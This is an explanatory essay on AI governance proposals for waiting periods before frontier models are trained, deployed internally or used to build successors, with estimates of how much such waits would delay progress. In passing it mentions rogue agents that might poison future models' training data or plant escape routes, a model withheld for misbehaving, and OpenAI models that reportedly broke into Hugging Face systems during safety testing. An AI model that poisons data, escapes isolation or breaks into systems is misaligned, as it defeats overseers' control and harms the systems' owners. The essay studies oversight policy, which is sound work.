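Training is also harder to undo than internal use. If a lab stops its staff from using a model, the risks of that use end, but someone could still steal the weights. A lab needs strong security by the time the weights exist, so a lab that won't have it by then has a reason to delay training.

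Delaying internal use can also slow AI models' contribution to building better ones. Ortutay reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic would have had reason to add because its researchers were faster.

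Even at the lower share, models that outsiders haven't tested could be contributing a lot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries that rogue agents could poison the training data of future models or leave them ways to escape from isolated test systems (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). A lab's internal models also tend to be stronger than its public ones. Brinton used METR's data to compare the two at Anthropic from late February to late September 2026 and found that the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index (*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*).

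### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, and will delay it further if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

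Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay reports that Amodei also said these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Most of the later work on a model depends on pre-training, so the postponement could delay the release by the full six weeks. The effect would be smaller if the extra preparation prevented a later delay. For example, if unfinished security work would otherwise have held back the trained model for 15 days, the postponement would add only 27 days. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their methods while they wait, which may shorten training or produce a better model.

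Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, alongside the pause in general releases over misuse classifiers. The Straits Times does not report the length of the internal delay. Such a delay holds up a release only if the release depends on something the lab learns from wide internal use.

Under the new, narrower waiting period, Anthropic won't use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" in research meant to make later models more capable for 14 days after training it. The wording allows staff to use the model for safety research, security or office work during that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which Amodei described as an experiment and a small first step.

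Anthropic can test the model and prepare its release during the wait, so the wait needn't delay that model's release. A possible exception is a release that depends on reports from staff. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on employees' judgments of how much the model could contribute to research, which they can't judge well without using it for research. If employees needed 10 days of use to write their reports, a 14-day wait would move the reports from day 10 to day 24. This would delay the release only if everything else was ready before day 24. A model with six weeks of internal use before release, like Mythos Preview, would have enough time for both the wait and the reports.

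The effect of the wait also depends on when training counts as finished. For example, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. If the 14 days start only when the final version is ready, Anthropic would need a separate rule for earlier versions that are good enough to help with research.

### Proposals for longer waits

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period before labs can use frontier models with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. It would not block other uses. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei doesn't object to labs using AI for mundane research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, which they have long done. He wants to prevent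 models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or put one to internal use, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Some conditions that now apply to a public release would then apply weeks or months earlier.

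*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post by Anna Wang, proposes a broader restriction on internal use. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident.

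A hash lets the auditor record a checkpoint's date without receiving the weights. Even a small change to the weights produces a different hash, so the developer can't submit one checkpoint's hash and later claim that the waiting period applied to a better checkpoint.

The developer may continue training during the waiting period. Anna Wang decided against blocking training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. If a 60-day training run stopped for 10 days at each submission, a developer that submitted five checkpoints during the run would finish on day 110, while one that submitted a single checkpoint would finish on day 70.

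If training continues during the waits, both developers finish on day 60, and frequent filing becomes an advantage. With a 10-day wait, a developer that files every 5 days soon has a usable checkpoint that is never more than 15 days old. One that files every 30 days sometimes has to work with a checkpoint 40 days old. However, a developer has to test each checkpoint it files, so it might still file rarely to save effort.

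Stopping training would also create what Wang calls an algorithmic overhang. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during the stop, and the developer could apply them all at once when training resumed. The next model might then be a larger jump in capability than it would have been otherwise.

Patel would require a lab to have a model in public use for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that this would help labs learn about alignment problems and make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do. Labs would still build safeguards before the release, but any work that delayed the release would also delay their research. If safeguards took nine weeks, the lab would have to wait 153 days (63 + 90) after finishing the model before using it to build the next one. This would give labs a strong incentive to build safeguards early, but also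 to release the model with weak ones.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. The argument is strong for a model that a lab withholds because it misbehaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It is weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld largely because outsiders might misuse its hacking ability. A lab can choose and monitor its own staff much more easily than its customers.

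| Rule | Length of wait | What the lab can't do during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Use the model to make later models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to make later frontier models more capable |
| Anna Wang's proposal | 10 days at first, perhaps up to 90 | Use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing and its own further training |
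| Patel's proposal | At least 90 days of public use | Use the model to build its successor |

None of these rules would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because they all allow safety testing, and OpenAI's models broke in during safety testing. Labs also need to isolate the systems where they run these tests.

### How much the delays would slow AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much a waiting period would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to make similar estimates for superintelligence.

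| Wait for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns of delays are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, which he called generous. He assumed that the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress. Amodei's proposed law would cover only significantly more capable models, so its effect would probably be smaller than the estimate.

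The six-week pre-training delay looks much less important in the same model. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though his group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

This ranking is the reverse of what the lengths suggest, mainly because the 14-day wait applies to each new model while the pre-training delay happens once. A simplified calculation shows how the effect accumulates. Let W be the length of the wait and s the speed of research with a new model, relative to its speed with the previous one. Researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, so they lose only part of the time:

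time lost per model = W × (1 − 1/s)

If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait before internal use delays research by about 4.7 days per model, or 28 days over six models. A 60-day wait delays it by 20 days per model, or 120 days over six. The delays are longer if new models arrive before the previous wait has ended, because researchers then fall more than one model behind.

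Researchers also continue their work during the pre-training delay, using the lab's best existing models. They can test new ideas and improve the plan for the training run, so they recover some of the lost time when the run starts. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work might slow its capability research more than the delay does.

These estimates are for when AI reaches certain capabilities, which may be well before or after any particular release. The pre-training delay probably affects the release date of Anthropic's next model more than the 14-day wait does. The delay could push the release back by weeks, while the wait can overlap with release preparations.

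The model's dates are also sensitive to its assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work as July 2027. Bodkin's version of the model gives February 2029, mostly because it assumes that AI will improve more slowly at judging whether a good research result reflects real value. Changing that one assumption back moves the date to June 2027, a shift of 20 months and several times the estimated effect of a 60- to 90-day wait. The estimates are better evidence about which delays matter most than about how many days each would add.

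### Are the waits long enough?

Häggström calls 14 days inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during the waits. Amodei has said that the waiting period may get longer, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

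A 60-day wait would also fall short of Amodei's aims. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would gain about four months, and they point out that in September he wrote about the benefits of gaining "an extra year or two". Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

Limiting computing power for research might slow progress more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power that companies use for capability research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. Tadepalli's analysis also supports this approach, because it attributes more of Anthropic's acceleration to computing power and less to AI assistance.

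*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post by elifland and romeo (2026), rates caps on research compute as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and recommends combining the two if that is politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term. The post was partly a response to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute.

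### Coverage, cheating and rivals

Developers and auditors could disagree about which models have to wait. If a rule covers only models that are much better than their immediate predecessors, a developer can avoid it by improving in small steps. For example, if a gain of 5 points on some index triggers the wait and each new model gains 3, no model would have to wait. Anna Wang's proposal instead compares each model with the last one to complete a wait, so the second new model, with a total gain of 6 points, would trigger the rule. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

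The comparison still needs tests that can measure the gain, and Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. A rule could exempt only models clearly weaker than one that has already completed its wait, but this would also delay some harmless models.

Breaking the rule in secret would be harder to detect. A hash identifies the weights a developer filed, but it doesn't show what the developer did with them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would need to check how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise run prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on their proposal's website that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough if companies try hard to cheat, but they think additional measures could limit the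 error to about 6%. At Anthropic, METR's embedded staff might be able to check whether researchers follow the 14-day rule.

Rivals that don't wait are a more serious problem for a lab acting alone. Constantin reports that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. A law could make all US companies wait, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because the American models they could steal, or whose answers they could train on, would be weaker. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, which a waiting period wouldn't remove.

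These replies support a legally required wait more than a voluntary one, since a US rival would have the same advantages as Anthropic and could continue its work while Anthropic waited. If the AI Futures Project's estimates apply to a single company, a 14-day wait might delay Anthropic by two to four weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase most of a lead of a few months. That may be why Amodei recommends the longer period for the whole industry but has adopted a much shorter one at Anthropic.
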